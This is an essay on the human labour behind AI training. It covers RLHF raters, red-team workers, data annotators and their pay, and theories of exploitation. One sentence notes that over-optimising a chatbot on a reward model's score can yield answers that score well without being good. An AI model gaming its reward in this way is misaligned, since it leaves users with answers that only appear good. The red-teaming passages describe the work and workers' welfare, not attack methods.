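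At first, the reward model's scores predict contractors' choices poorly. For each pair, the training algorithm calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the contractor chose. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. The algorithm adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities the same.

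In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. It also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the version trained by imitation, because too much training on the score can produce answers that score well without being good. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. It could score as many answers as OpenAI chose to generate.

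Reward models were a reasonably faithful substitute for contractors' judgments. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices, and the models predicted other contractors' choices about 70% of the time.

Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. When both models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. A modest amount of human judgment did more to make the model useful to OpenAI's customers than a large increase in size.

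But preference training makes a model safe only if the preferences are about safety. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The model followed most harmful instructions, and when asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harm for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In one task, online workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to get it to do harmful things, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that training could steer the model away from it. The workers produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

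Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness data did worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Anthropic could not make the model harmless just by training it to be helpful, so it had to pay people to provoke the model. Models trained on both kinds of data were still very helpful and much harder to provoke. In a later phase, Anthropic retrained its models on new feedback roughly every week for five weeks and gave the retrained models back to the workers, so the human work continued alongside the training.

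### Who the raters were

The people who supplied these preferences worked on quite different terms from Sama's labellers. OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their judgments with those of its researchers. The contractors it hired could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. In a voluntary survey with 19 responses, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Most said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, although some found it repetitive. The survey was anonymous, but OpenAI ran it and about half the contractors did not answer, so it is fairly weak evidence that they were content.

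Anthropic hired Americans through Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk. It says it tried to pay all of them well above California's minimum wage, which was at least $13 an hour at the time. That minimum is about ten times what Sama's junior labellers took home, although it is a pre-tax figure and living costs are far higher in the United States. When a slower version of the model made tasks take longer, the workers complained and Anthropic raised the rate.

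A few people did much of this work. At one stage, about 20 Mechanical Turk workers had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. For *WebGPT (2021)*, an OpenAI project on a model that looks up answers online, 56 contractors from Upwork and the vendor Surge AI provided the data, and the five busiest supplied about half. Most of the contractors had a degree, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, including for a trial period. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback (2020)*, thanks its contractors by name for data it calls "essential".

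Safety training does not technically require hidden, badly paid labour. The same company that thanked some of its contractors in print sent its most disturbing text to Nairobi through a vendor it did not publicly name. The kind of task probably explains part of this difference in treatment. Researchers wanted thoughtful writing from their raters and needed to talk to them, whereas labelling passages for a filter is easier to divide up and hand to an outside firm.

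Anthropic's project also had a smaller division among its workers. About 30 selected workers regularly received the high-priority tasks and had daily contact with the researchers. A second group, from Mechanical Turk, worked less regularly and mostly had the job of provoking harmful answers, so workers without steady schedules did much of the most unpleasant work. Anthropic warned workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the other task.

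### Red teaming as a job

Provoking a model in this way is a form of red teaming, and companies now organize this work in many different ways. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes who does it. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, including Mary Gray, who co-wrote *Ghost Work*. Their essay draws on earlier studies, including some of their own, and does not report new fieldwork.

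Some red teamers are permanent employees of AI companies, who have job security but may not be able to refuse a request or speak publicly about what they find. Others are outside experts, such as the more than 50 whom OpenAI brought in to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues say that companies often reward such experts with prestige, free use of their models or the prospect of a job, rather than money. Smaller AI firms can hire specialist security companies, and vendors supply crowdworkers by the hundred. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading chatbots produce harmful output, and the organisers made it possible for novices and even children to join in.

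These people may type similar prompts into similar models, but their protection depends on who recruited them. An employee may have access to company counselling, while a volunteer or crowdworker gets whatever the organisers decide to provide. A worker several contracts away from the AI company has more trouble establishing who has any obligation to them.

Red teaming strains workers much as moderation does, but red teamers also prompt the disturbing output themselves, and they may have to think like a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist and plan what that person would ask. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red teamer who suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They argue that this work can cause moral injury, distress from acting against one's moral code, and compare it to the loss of self that some undercover police officers experience.

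They also acknowledge that there is little direct research on how red teaming affects people. The comparison with moderators is reasonable where the material is the same, but we can't use it to estimate how common serious harm is, because many red teamers spend their time on software flaws or factual errors and may never see anything disturbing. Low use of support services is also weak evidence of safety. The DEF CON organisers concluded that their event was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they don't know the service exists.

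In *Organization Matters (2025)*, a qualitative study of red teamers, participants consistently said that their organisations failed to acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. One participant said that men outnumbered women on their team at first, but managers gradually moved women onto testing pornographic content until women did all of it. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left. One person's account of one team does not establish a general pattern, but it shows how an apparently voluntary opt-out can shift the worst material onto colleagues who find it harder to refuse.

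Automation would spare some people this work, but *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming (2025)* argues against treating full automation and no automation as the only options. Social media companies automated much of their moderation, and users complained that the systems wrongly flagged harmless posts, especially on LGBTQ+ topics. The paper proposes tools that reduce how much harmful material people see but leave them the work that needs their expertise. Gillespie and colleagues also worry that companies that regard red teaming as automated will spend less on looking after the people who still do it.

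### What AI feedback replaced

Anthropic had already automated one part of this labour in 2022. *Constitutional AI (2022)* describes how the company trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then learned from the revisions. A model also judged which of two answers was less harmful, and these judgments, known as AI feedback, replaced the workers' choices in preference training. The formula for the reward model stayed the same.

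This almost fully replaced the 44,000 comparisons that people had made by coaxing a chatbot into bad behaviour. It saves money, and fewer people have to choose the worse of two vile answers. But as at Sama, workers lose pay when the work disappears, even if it disappears for good reasons.

Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness. The model that did the criticising had also been trained on human preference judgments, so the AI rater was partly a product of earlier data work. The researchers expected that future versions could do without human labels for helpfulness too, but said they aimed to make human supervision more efficient rather than end it.

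Outsiders can't easily tell how far AI feedback has since replaced people. Anthropic's description of its data workers as of 2025 still included choosing preferred outputs and testing models for safety vulnerabilities. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully automate judgments about harm, because the standards are contested and keep changing. I think they are only partly right. A capable model can apply a standard to millions of answers, and can probably adapt when the standard changes. Deciding what the standard is still requires people, but far fewer than labelling does.

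### Specialists and cameras

AI companies have begun to buy other kinds of human work. According to 凤凰网, the industry started to worry in about 2025 that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable enough to use. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error without a person judging each attempt. No such check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like.

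Katya, the writer whose Mercor project ended after two days, had been doing this work. She made up questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that an ideal answer had to meet. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The criteria can be used to mark any number of attempts at the same task, whereas a rater's click settles only one comparison. Mercor later offered Katya more familiar work, scoring chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

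Workers in these jobs include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Pay varies widely, even for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which a job board compiles from vendors' advertisements, compared roles open to American residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. In a typical category, the best-paying platform offered about four times as much as the worst, although jobs within a category may differ in difficulty.

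Robot developers need recordings of people using their hands. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots") (易, 2026) describes a sewing-machine operator in a Chinese clothing factory who wears a small camera on her head while she works. The factory pays her an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for footage of her laying out, folding and stitching cloth. Nearly everyone in the factory now wears a camera, and many don't know what happens to the videos.

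Others film at home. Mifeng, a Chinese data company, pays only for usable footage, at a basic 20 yuan an hour, rising to 45 with daily bonuses. It also charges workers 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment, so a worker on the basic rate has to produce about one to two usable hours a day to cover the rent. Footage recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, according to 易. Some of the difference between that price and workers' pay goes to cleaning and labelling the video, as some of Sama's $12.50 paid for supervisors and offices.

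The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video within two years, from as many as 600,000 people. If that many took part, each would contribute about 17 hours on average, enough for only a small side income. The American robot maker Figure says that people in 112 countries have uploaded 37.5 million videos to its app. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women across India who record their own housework. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who has written about her experience of doing this. According to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), a start-up that pays gig workers for such videos says that three leading AI laboratories are among its customers.

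Demand for the footage may not last. Video doesn't record force or touch, human bodies differ from robots, and after many clips of the same task, such as folding a shirt, another adds little. But training on the footage seems to work so far. Nvidia trained a robot model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and the model's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

These developments suggest that AI companies' reliance on human labour has shifted towards two kinds of work rather than fallen. Models have taken over some of the routine judging, while companies pay professionals for expertise and large numbers of other people, often very little, for recordings of ordinary physical work. Most of the specialist work and all of the filming teach models skills rather than safety, so their growth does not show that safety training needs more people than it used to. Harmlessness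 labelling may well need fewer. No company has published the hours of human work behind a current model's safety training, so outsiders cannot tell how many people still do what Sama's labellers did.

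## How instructions and working conditions shape what models learn

A model trained on labels learns to reproduce them, including their mistakes and omissions. The main technical claim of critical labour research is that a label reflects the categories the client offered, the annotator's background, and what the annotator stands to lose by disagreeing, as well as the picture or sentence being labelled.

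### Who settles a disputed label

Much of the evidence comes from fieldwork by the sociologist Milagros Miceli. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) report on several weeks at two image annotation companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched people work and held 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

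On one project in Sofia, annotators labelled photographs for a client building facial recognition for mobile phones. They drew a box around each face and labelled it by sex, age band and ethnicity. The ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". None was named for the region most of the annotators came from. The researchers asked how anyone could tell from a photograph that a woman was over 65. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" None of the annotators had asked him about the labels. The company's founder said that if they had been unsure, they would have asked the client and usually obeyed the answer.

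In Buenos Aires, a client left more to the team, asking them to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station and devise the categories themselves. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups and SUVs, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. The freedom made them uneasy. The client was comparing several annotation companies, and the quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most.

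Questions about a disputed label normally went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

Online platforms settle disputes with less discussion. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms that operate in Venezuela and an Argentine annotation company. ("Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, practices and objects through which power works.) They collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. All three platforms checked accuracy by giving a worker the same item twice to see whether the answers matched and by comparing answers with existing labels. Apparently they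 also compared workers' answers with one another and treated the most common answer as correct. Workers with low scores could lose access to a task or the whole platform, sometimes along with money they had already earned.

These checks measure whether labels follow the client's instructions, so a worker can give the right label and still fail. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latin American reader would. Another client told workers not to label a certain kind of image as racist. The researchers found one such image, a meme of figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven, and considered it plainly antisemitic. A machine learning engineer in Berlin told them how the industry defines bad data in practice: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines."

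Workers adapted to the scoring by writing one another guides in Spanish, which helped them stay close to the majority's answers. They wrote the guides partly because the instructions were often in English. Agreement between workers is less informative when they follow the same guide, because their answers are not independent judgments.

Most workers needed the money too much to argue. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average, while the national minimum wage, by their account, was around $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, paid for her insulin with this income and said she could not risk losing the work.

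Some gaps in instructions could be dangerous. One document for labelling street scenes at first covered people sitting on the ground or on a bench, but not people lying there. Until the client added a label for them, even a careful annotator had no instruction for labelling someone asleep in the street, and platform workers usually had no way to tell the client about such a gap.

The fieldwork shows convincingly that clients' definitions prevail, but it has limits. The two studies are not independent, because they quote several of the same Argentine employees under the same code names, and the same remark by the Bulgarian founder. Miceli and Posada found the platform workers through online groups and personal referrals. Neither study included training a model on the disputed labels to see what difference they made. Clients also have good reasons to want uniform labels. A trainer at one platform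 told workers to "think like a machine" because a self-driving car has to distinguish a police car from an ordinary one. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardisation is not harmful in itself, but they object to standards that serve only the client's profit.

### Studying power instead of bias

Computer scientists have long worried that annotators' personal opinions distort data, and have designed methods to detect and correct for them. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) argues that much of this research is misdirected. The research assumes that every item has one true label, that annotators are free enough to depart from it, and that their own judgment makes data worse. The fieldwork casts most doubt on the second assumption, because annotators who may lose their income for a wrong answer have little freedom to express their opinions.

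The phrase "studying up" comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor. For data work, this means studying what clients want, why they chose their categories and who settled disputes. The three researchers also want the documents that accompany datasets to record this history. Existing templates include, for instance, a question about whether a dataset identifies people by race, but later users cannot learn from a list of racial categories who chose them or how annotators matched faces to them.

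Their opening example is Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans after an algorithm classified their names as false. An engineer looking for bias would add more Indigenous names to the training data. Someone studying power would also ask who gets to decide what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

That question is worth asking, and better data can't answer it. But the proposal works better as an addition to research on bias than as a replacement for it. We can know that a client imposed a category without knowing whether the category is a bad one or what to use instead. Annotators also disagree under shared instructions, as OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT did on about a quarter of comparisons. Miceli and colleagues themselves call for dialogue between the two kinds of research.

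The critics' claim also contains a tension, because the more tightly a client controls the labels, the less an annotator's background can affect them. Control is probably tightest where an instruction can spell out the right answer, as in labeling car parts. It is looser when a company asks raters which of two chatbot answers is better, so the choice of raters can matter a great deal.

### When 60% of raters prefer one answer

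Suppose that 100 raters compare two answers, A and B, to a question that divides people. Sixty prefer A. In preference training, the reward model has to give scores that predict this 60% chance, so the gap between the two scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap is small, but training can magnify it. How much depends on β, a number the developers choose that sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start, it best balances score and penalty by giving A with probability σ(0.41/β), where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability.

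Replacing 20 of the 60 people who preferred A with people who prefer B changes the split to 40 to 60 and the gap to −0.41, which reverses the results.

| Penalty strength (β) | Chance of answer A if 60% of raters prefer it | Chance of answer A if 40% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The chatbot reproduces the raters' disagreement when the penalty is strong, but gives the majority's answer nearly every time when the penalty is weak. A user would then have no sign that 40% of the raters disagreed. Replacing a fifth of the raters is enough to turn a chatbot that almost always answers A into one that almost always answers B, even if no rater changes their mind and the algorithm stays the same.

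In practice, aligning a model with "human preferences" means training it on the preferences of the people a company hired, whom a vendor may have chosen for their price or availability. The reward model in this example already predicts the raters' choices exactly, so greater accuracy would not make the trained model respect the minority's view or tell users that people disagree. Either goal would require a different training target.

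The example leaves out a lot. A real chatbot can choose among many answers, and one that fairly explained both views might beat both A and B. If the question contains clues about the user, the model can learn to answer differently for different people. Companies also screen raters and tell them what to prefer. Replacing the raters with AI feedback would not make the judgments neutral. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, cites research showing that models used as judges have biases of their own.

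The reasons for the split are also missing. The reward model would learn the same gap of 0.41 whether A and B expressed different values, or B was correct but A sounded better and 60 of the raters had no time to check.

### Do better conditions produce better labels?

If hurried raters choose the wrong answer, giving them more time should make the model more reliable. Critics often extend this argument to pay and job security. Miceli and Posada suggest that improving working conditions may cost companies less than trying to remove bias from a dataset afterwards. But better conditions make AI safer only if they affect the labels, the labels affect the model's behaviour, and the change in behaviour matters for safety.

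Workers' reports support the first step. American raters complained that time limits were too short for accurate work. Sama's staff in Nairobi asked about a borderline label, and no answer was recorded. Quality checks also cost money. On the petrol station project, each annotator counted one kind of vehicle to save time, which left nobody to catch their mistakes. The analyst expected the client to refuse to pay for a second count.

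The clients whom Miceli and Posada interviewed agreed that platforms are cheaper than annotation companies but deliver worse data. They attributed the better data to the companies' stable teams and the chance to talk to a project manager. If the companies' data really is better, higher wages for annotators are unlikely to be the main reason. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, a 2026 article, reports International Labour Organization surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which data workers in India earned $2.20 an hour at outsourcing companies and $3.90 on platforms, while both groups in Kenya earned $1.10. The article also states that low wages make workers put speed before accuracy, but it gives no measurements of accuracy.

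Research on "data cascades" is relevant to the second step, from data to models. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, use the term for data problems that compound over a project and cause harm later. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and wildlife protection in India, the United States and parts of Africa. Of these, 92% described at least one cascade and 45% described two or more.

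Some cascades had serious consequences. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with small specks of dust. In India, patrollers disputed the predictions of a system built to show where poachers would strike, and the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from their data. Following the predictions could have sent patrols to the wrong places and left poachers free elsewhere. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

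Sambasivan and colleagues blame a culture that rewards building models and treats data as a chore, which fits the labour researchers' account. Developers had to show results quickly, and clients were reluctant to pay for good data. But annotators' conditions were only a small part of the problem. The most common type of cascade, which 55% of interviewees reported, came from changes in the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera. Developers' lack of expertise in the field they were working in affected 43%, conflicting rewards 32%, and poor documentation between organisations 21%. Conflicting rewards come closest to the labour argument, and they were much more common in the African interviews (8 of 14) than in the American ones (2 of 16). All these figures come from developers' accounts of their own projects. The researchers did not interview annotators as a group or compare well-treated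 annotators with badly treated ones.

Experiments on pay complicate the simplest version of the critics' claim. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) varied what they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to put images in order and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not more accurate work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than the others. But people did better work for less money when they had to finish a whole puzzle to earn anything than when they were paid for each word.

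Later experiments qualify the result. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not on others. They concluded that a bonus helps only where more effort produces a better answer. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) found that pay affected the quality of data from Mechanical Turk workers in India but not in the United States. American results may therefore not apply to the countries where much data work takes place.

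These experiments used short tasks and mostly varied only pay. They did not test whether job security, longer deadlines or answering workers' questions improves labels. The evidence against relying on higher pay alone is therefore fairly good, but the case for time, training and contact with the client rests mainly on reports from workers and clients.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, offer a way to tell when conditions should matter. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects. Their central point is that annotation teams usually judge quality by whether annotators agree, which shows at most that a measurement is repeatable. Agreement does not show that the measurement is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. The annotators in Sofia raised no doubts about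 the ethnicity labels, but even perfect agreement among them would not have shown that the labels were right.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. The Sofia photographs could have involved all of them. An annotator in a hurry might click "man" for a woman. The instructions put two-year-olds in both the "baby" band and the next one up, an ambiguity that only the client could remove permanently. No annotator, however well paid, can reliably tell from a snapshot whether someone is 64 or 66. The choice of keywords for a picture is partly a matter of taste, and the ethnicity an annotator sees may depend on where the annotator grew up. Better working conditions, such as more time, would directly address error, and they would help with ambiguity if annotators were free to question the client. The other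 three problems call for a different task or a different choice of annotators.

Even accurate labels don't guarantee a safe system. Miceli and colleagues point out that a facial recognition system that works well can still be dangerous when an oppressive government uses it. There would be strong reasons to pay data workers properly and protect them from trauma even if doing so made no difference to the model.

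### Annotation with the people concerned

Some researchers have tried giving annotators a say in the categories. *Reimagining Data Work* describes workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The organisers wanted to learn whether AI tools could help reporters cover such killings responsibly. Participants worked in several languages and discussed the articles together, then continued annotating in their own time.

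Discussion brought out context that an isolated annotator would miss, but the organisers still needed standard labels. They had to limit how much context to consider and aimed for what they call a "tactical consensus". They also had to balance full participation against the emotional strain of the subject. Payment was delicate because they wanted to recognise the participants' labour without turning a collaboration into a transaction.

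Workshops like these are hard to reproduce on a commercial scale. Five of the six researchers had already worked together for five years on a project with a large network of activists, and few companies could assemble such a group for each new task. Discussion also takes time. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons for its early work on helpfulness and harm. If groups of ten had discussed each one for five minutes, the work would have taken 135,000 person-hours, compared with 13,500 if one person had spent five minutes on each.

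A company could still use workshops to write the instructions and settle the cases that annotators dispute, where they would make the most difference, and leave most of the labelling to individuals. This would work only if the company gave up some control. The team in Buenos Aires spent its time trying to guess which categories the client wanted for the petrol station, even though it was free to choose its own.

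## Three accounts of what is wrong with data work

Critics of data work give three main reasons for calling it unjust. Some argue that owners keep an unfair share of what workers produce, others that the industry continues a colonial division of labour, and others that it denies skilled workers their standing. Many authors combine these explanations, but we can separate them by asking whether anything would still be wrong if every data worker's pay doubled while the contracts, clients, tasks and owners stayed the same.

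### An unfair share

Exploiting people, in the moral sense, means taking unfair advantage of them. Karl Marx gave the best-known account of how employers do this. Workers own no factories or land, so they have to work for people who do. They produce more value in a day than it costs to keep them alive and working, but their wages cover only that cost. The owner keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value.

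In AI, platforms, models and data centres take the place of the factory. Mitra's *AI as politic of class exploitation* applies the argument to labellers and moderators, to artists and programmers whose work companies take from the web without paying, and to people who produce useful data just by using software. Companies can then replace some of these people with the resulting models, which further weakens their bargaining position.

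The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) shows what doubling pay would do, using an example in which an employer pays $3 for an hour of work that is worth $10 to the employer. The worker needs $2 an hour to live on. Marx measured the rate of exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages.

| | Pay of $3 an hour | Pay of $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer keeps | $7 | $4 |
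| What the worker gains above subsistence | $1 | $4 |
| Rate of exploitation | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Doubling the wage divides the gains equally, but on Marx's account it reduces the exploitation without ending it. To end it, workers would have to own what they work with, for example through cooperatives that hold a stake in the models. People whose data companies take for free would gain nothing from the raise, because they are paid no wage.

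Marx's argument that workers are exploited relies on the theory that labour is the source of all value, which economists largely abandoned after the 1870s. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to defend the argument without that theory, claiming it is enough that workers make the product and owners keep part of its value. This defence works better for a shirt than for a chatbot, because data workers supply one of many inputs and nobody knows how much of the chatbot's value comes from their labels.

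Evidence for the Marxian account would have to show who keeps the money from data work. *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines* (Banerjee and Hamza, 2026) cites industry estimates of about 70,000 annotators in India in 2021 and an Indian market worth about $250 million. If those figures describe the same workforce, the industry took in roughly $3,600 a year per annotator, before paying for rent, equipment and managers. Indian vendors could hardly double wages from that revenue, so if there is a large surplus, it goes to their clients.

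The Marxian account also does not easily distinguish a Venezuelan who earns $20 a week from an attorney who earns $400 an hour, since both may produce more than they earn. And it leaves out psychological injury. A cooperative that labelled descriptions of child abuse could harm its members as badly as Sama's project harmed its staff.

### Unfair deals that benefit both sides

A deal can be unfair even if both sides gain from it. Someone who sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert takes unfair advantage of her, although she is better off buying it. The deal can't be unfair because she gets too small a share of the gains, since she gets 99.9% of them if she values her life at $1 million.

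The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard, which is the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. By this standard, a client wrongs data workers by paying them less than they would earn in such a market. The natural remedies are minimum rates, published prices and more clients competing for the same workers.

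There is good evidence that one large marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, falls short of this standard. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) measured its clients' power to set wages. (Monopsony is the power of a buyer, here of labour, who faces little competition.) They analysed a large collection of posted tasks and reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave a labour supply elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a client who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of the workforce (VoxEU, *Monopsony in online labour markets*).

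A short calculation shows how low pay could fall. Let v be what a task is worth to the client, w the pay and ε the elasticity, so that the number of willing workers is proportional to w^ε. The client's profit is then proportional to

(v − w) × w^ε

which is greatest when w = v × ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the client would pay about 9% of what the task is worth. Doubling the pay would raise this to 18%, while clients in a competitive market would bid it up towards 100%. In practice, many clients probably don't use their full power, and they may pay more to get work done quickly. The estimate also comes from an online marketplace and may not apply to a vendor's office in Nairobi.

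In other cases, Wertheimer's standard may be too easy to meet. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that it ignores how well off the two sides are apart from the deal, and the philosopher Ruth Sample has criticised it as conservative. If thousands of jobless graduates compete for a few openings, even a competitive wage may be very low. By Wertheimer's standard, doubling pay would then remove any unfairness, and the original pay may not have been unfair at all.

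Some philosophers think the problem is something other than pay. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, disputes the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. For Nicholas Vrousalis, the wrong is domination, in which one person uses power over another to get rich. Olivia, the Venezuelan who paid for insulin with her platform income and was afraid to risk losing it, seems a clear case. If her pay doubled, she could save a little and perhaps argue more, but the platform could still cut her off. Researchers have to study management as well as wages to find out how common such domination is. Qin (2026) recommends this to researchers in human-computer interaction, and asks them to analyse how workers come to consent.

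But power can't fully explain what is wrong with data work. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller profits from customers' hunger without wronging them if the price is fair.

### A colonial division of labour

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), argue that companies now appropriate human life in the form of data, much as colonial powers appropriated land and minerals. Their theory covers anyone with a phone, in rich and poor countries alike, so paid labelling is only part of it. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, addresses data work more directly. It treats hidden data work as one example of coloniality, the survival of colonial patterns of power after colonial rule has ended. Two of its three authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Julian Posada, who studied the Venezuelan platforms with Milagros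 Miceli, applied the same concept to Latin American workers in his doctoral thesis, *The Coloniality of Data Work* (2022).

The argument starts from colonial economies, in which poor regions supplied labour and raw materials while rich ones kept the profits and made the decisions. Data work is often divided between regions in the same way. Critics of data work say this is because colonial rule left behind shared languages, business ties and unequal bargaining power between countries. They conclude that the wrong lies in the relation between regions, so higher wages can't correct it.

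Where data work is done is fairly well documented, but the claim that it continues colonial relations needs more evidence. Pidoux and colleagues cite research finding that outsourcing firms often choose locations for their labour costs and their historical ties to the client's country, such as those between France and Madagascar. Low wages and a shared language could explain the same choice, but French is common in Madagascar because France colonised it, so these explanations are hard to separate. A better test would be whether French clients prefer Madagascar to equally cheap places where workers learned French for other reasons.

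Their stronger evidence is that African workers protect users in rich, mostly English-speaking markets, while platforms devote little or no moderation to many African languages, even though online incitement accompanied mass violence in Tigray. The moderators also have to apply guidelines written for other societies. The researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi calls this "digital apartheid". Raising moderators' pay in Nairobi would not give people in Ethiopia more protection.

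The remedy would transfer control as well as money. Platforms would moderate content in the languages of the countries where their moderators live, and firms and communities there would own more of the data and decide how others may use it. Critics who describe the problem as colonial don't always propose this. Banerjee and Hamza call data work "a contemporary form of colonial extraction", but most of their remedies are ordinary labour standards that an American rater could also ask for, such as fair wages, stable contracts and collective bargaining.

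That rater is also the main problem for the colonial account, which explains little about badly paid data workers in the United States or the Chinese factory workers who film their own hands for Chinese companies. The account can also hide exploitation by local owners, since some of the firms on the African map have their headquarters in Africa.

### Denied standing

The philosopher Axel Honneth argues that people need recognition from others to develop a sound relation to themselves. They need care from those close to them, equal rights, and esteem for what they contribute. In his view, a society that withholds these things wrongs people even if it meets their material needs.

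In *Making AI work*, Waelen and Deranty (2026) apply this theory to everyone who helps to produce AI, from miners to researchers. They argue that the industry fails to recognise many of them, both as workers and as inhabitants of the "majority world", the poorer countries where most people live. Without rejecting theories of exploitation, they chose Honneth's approach because the harms also arise from social, cultural and geopolitical power, which an account of wages alone would miss.

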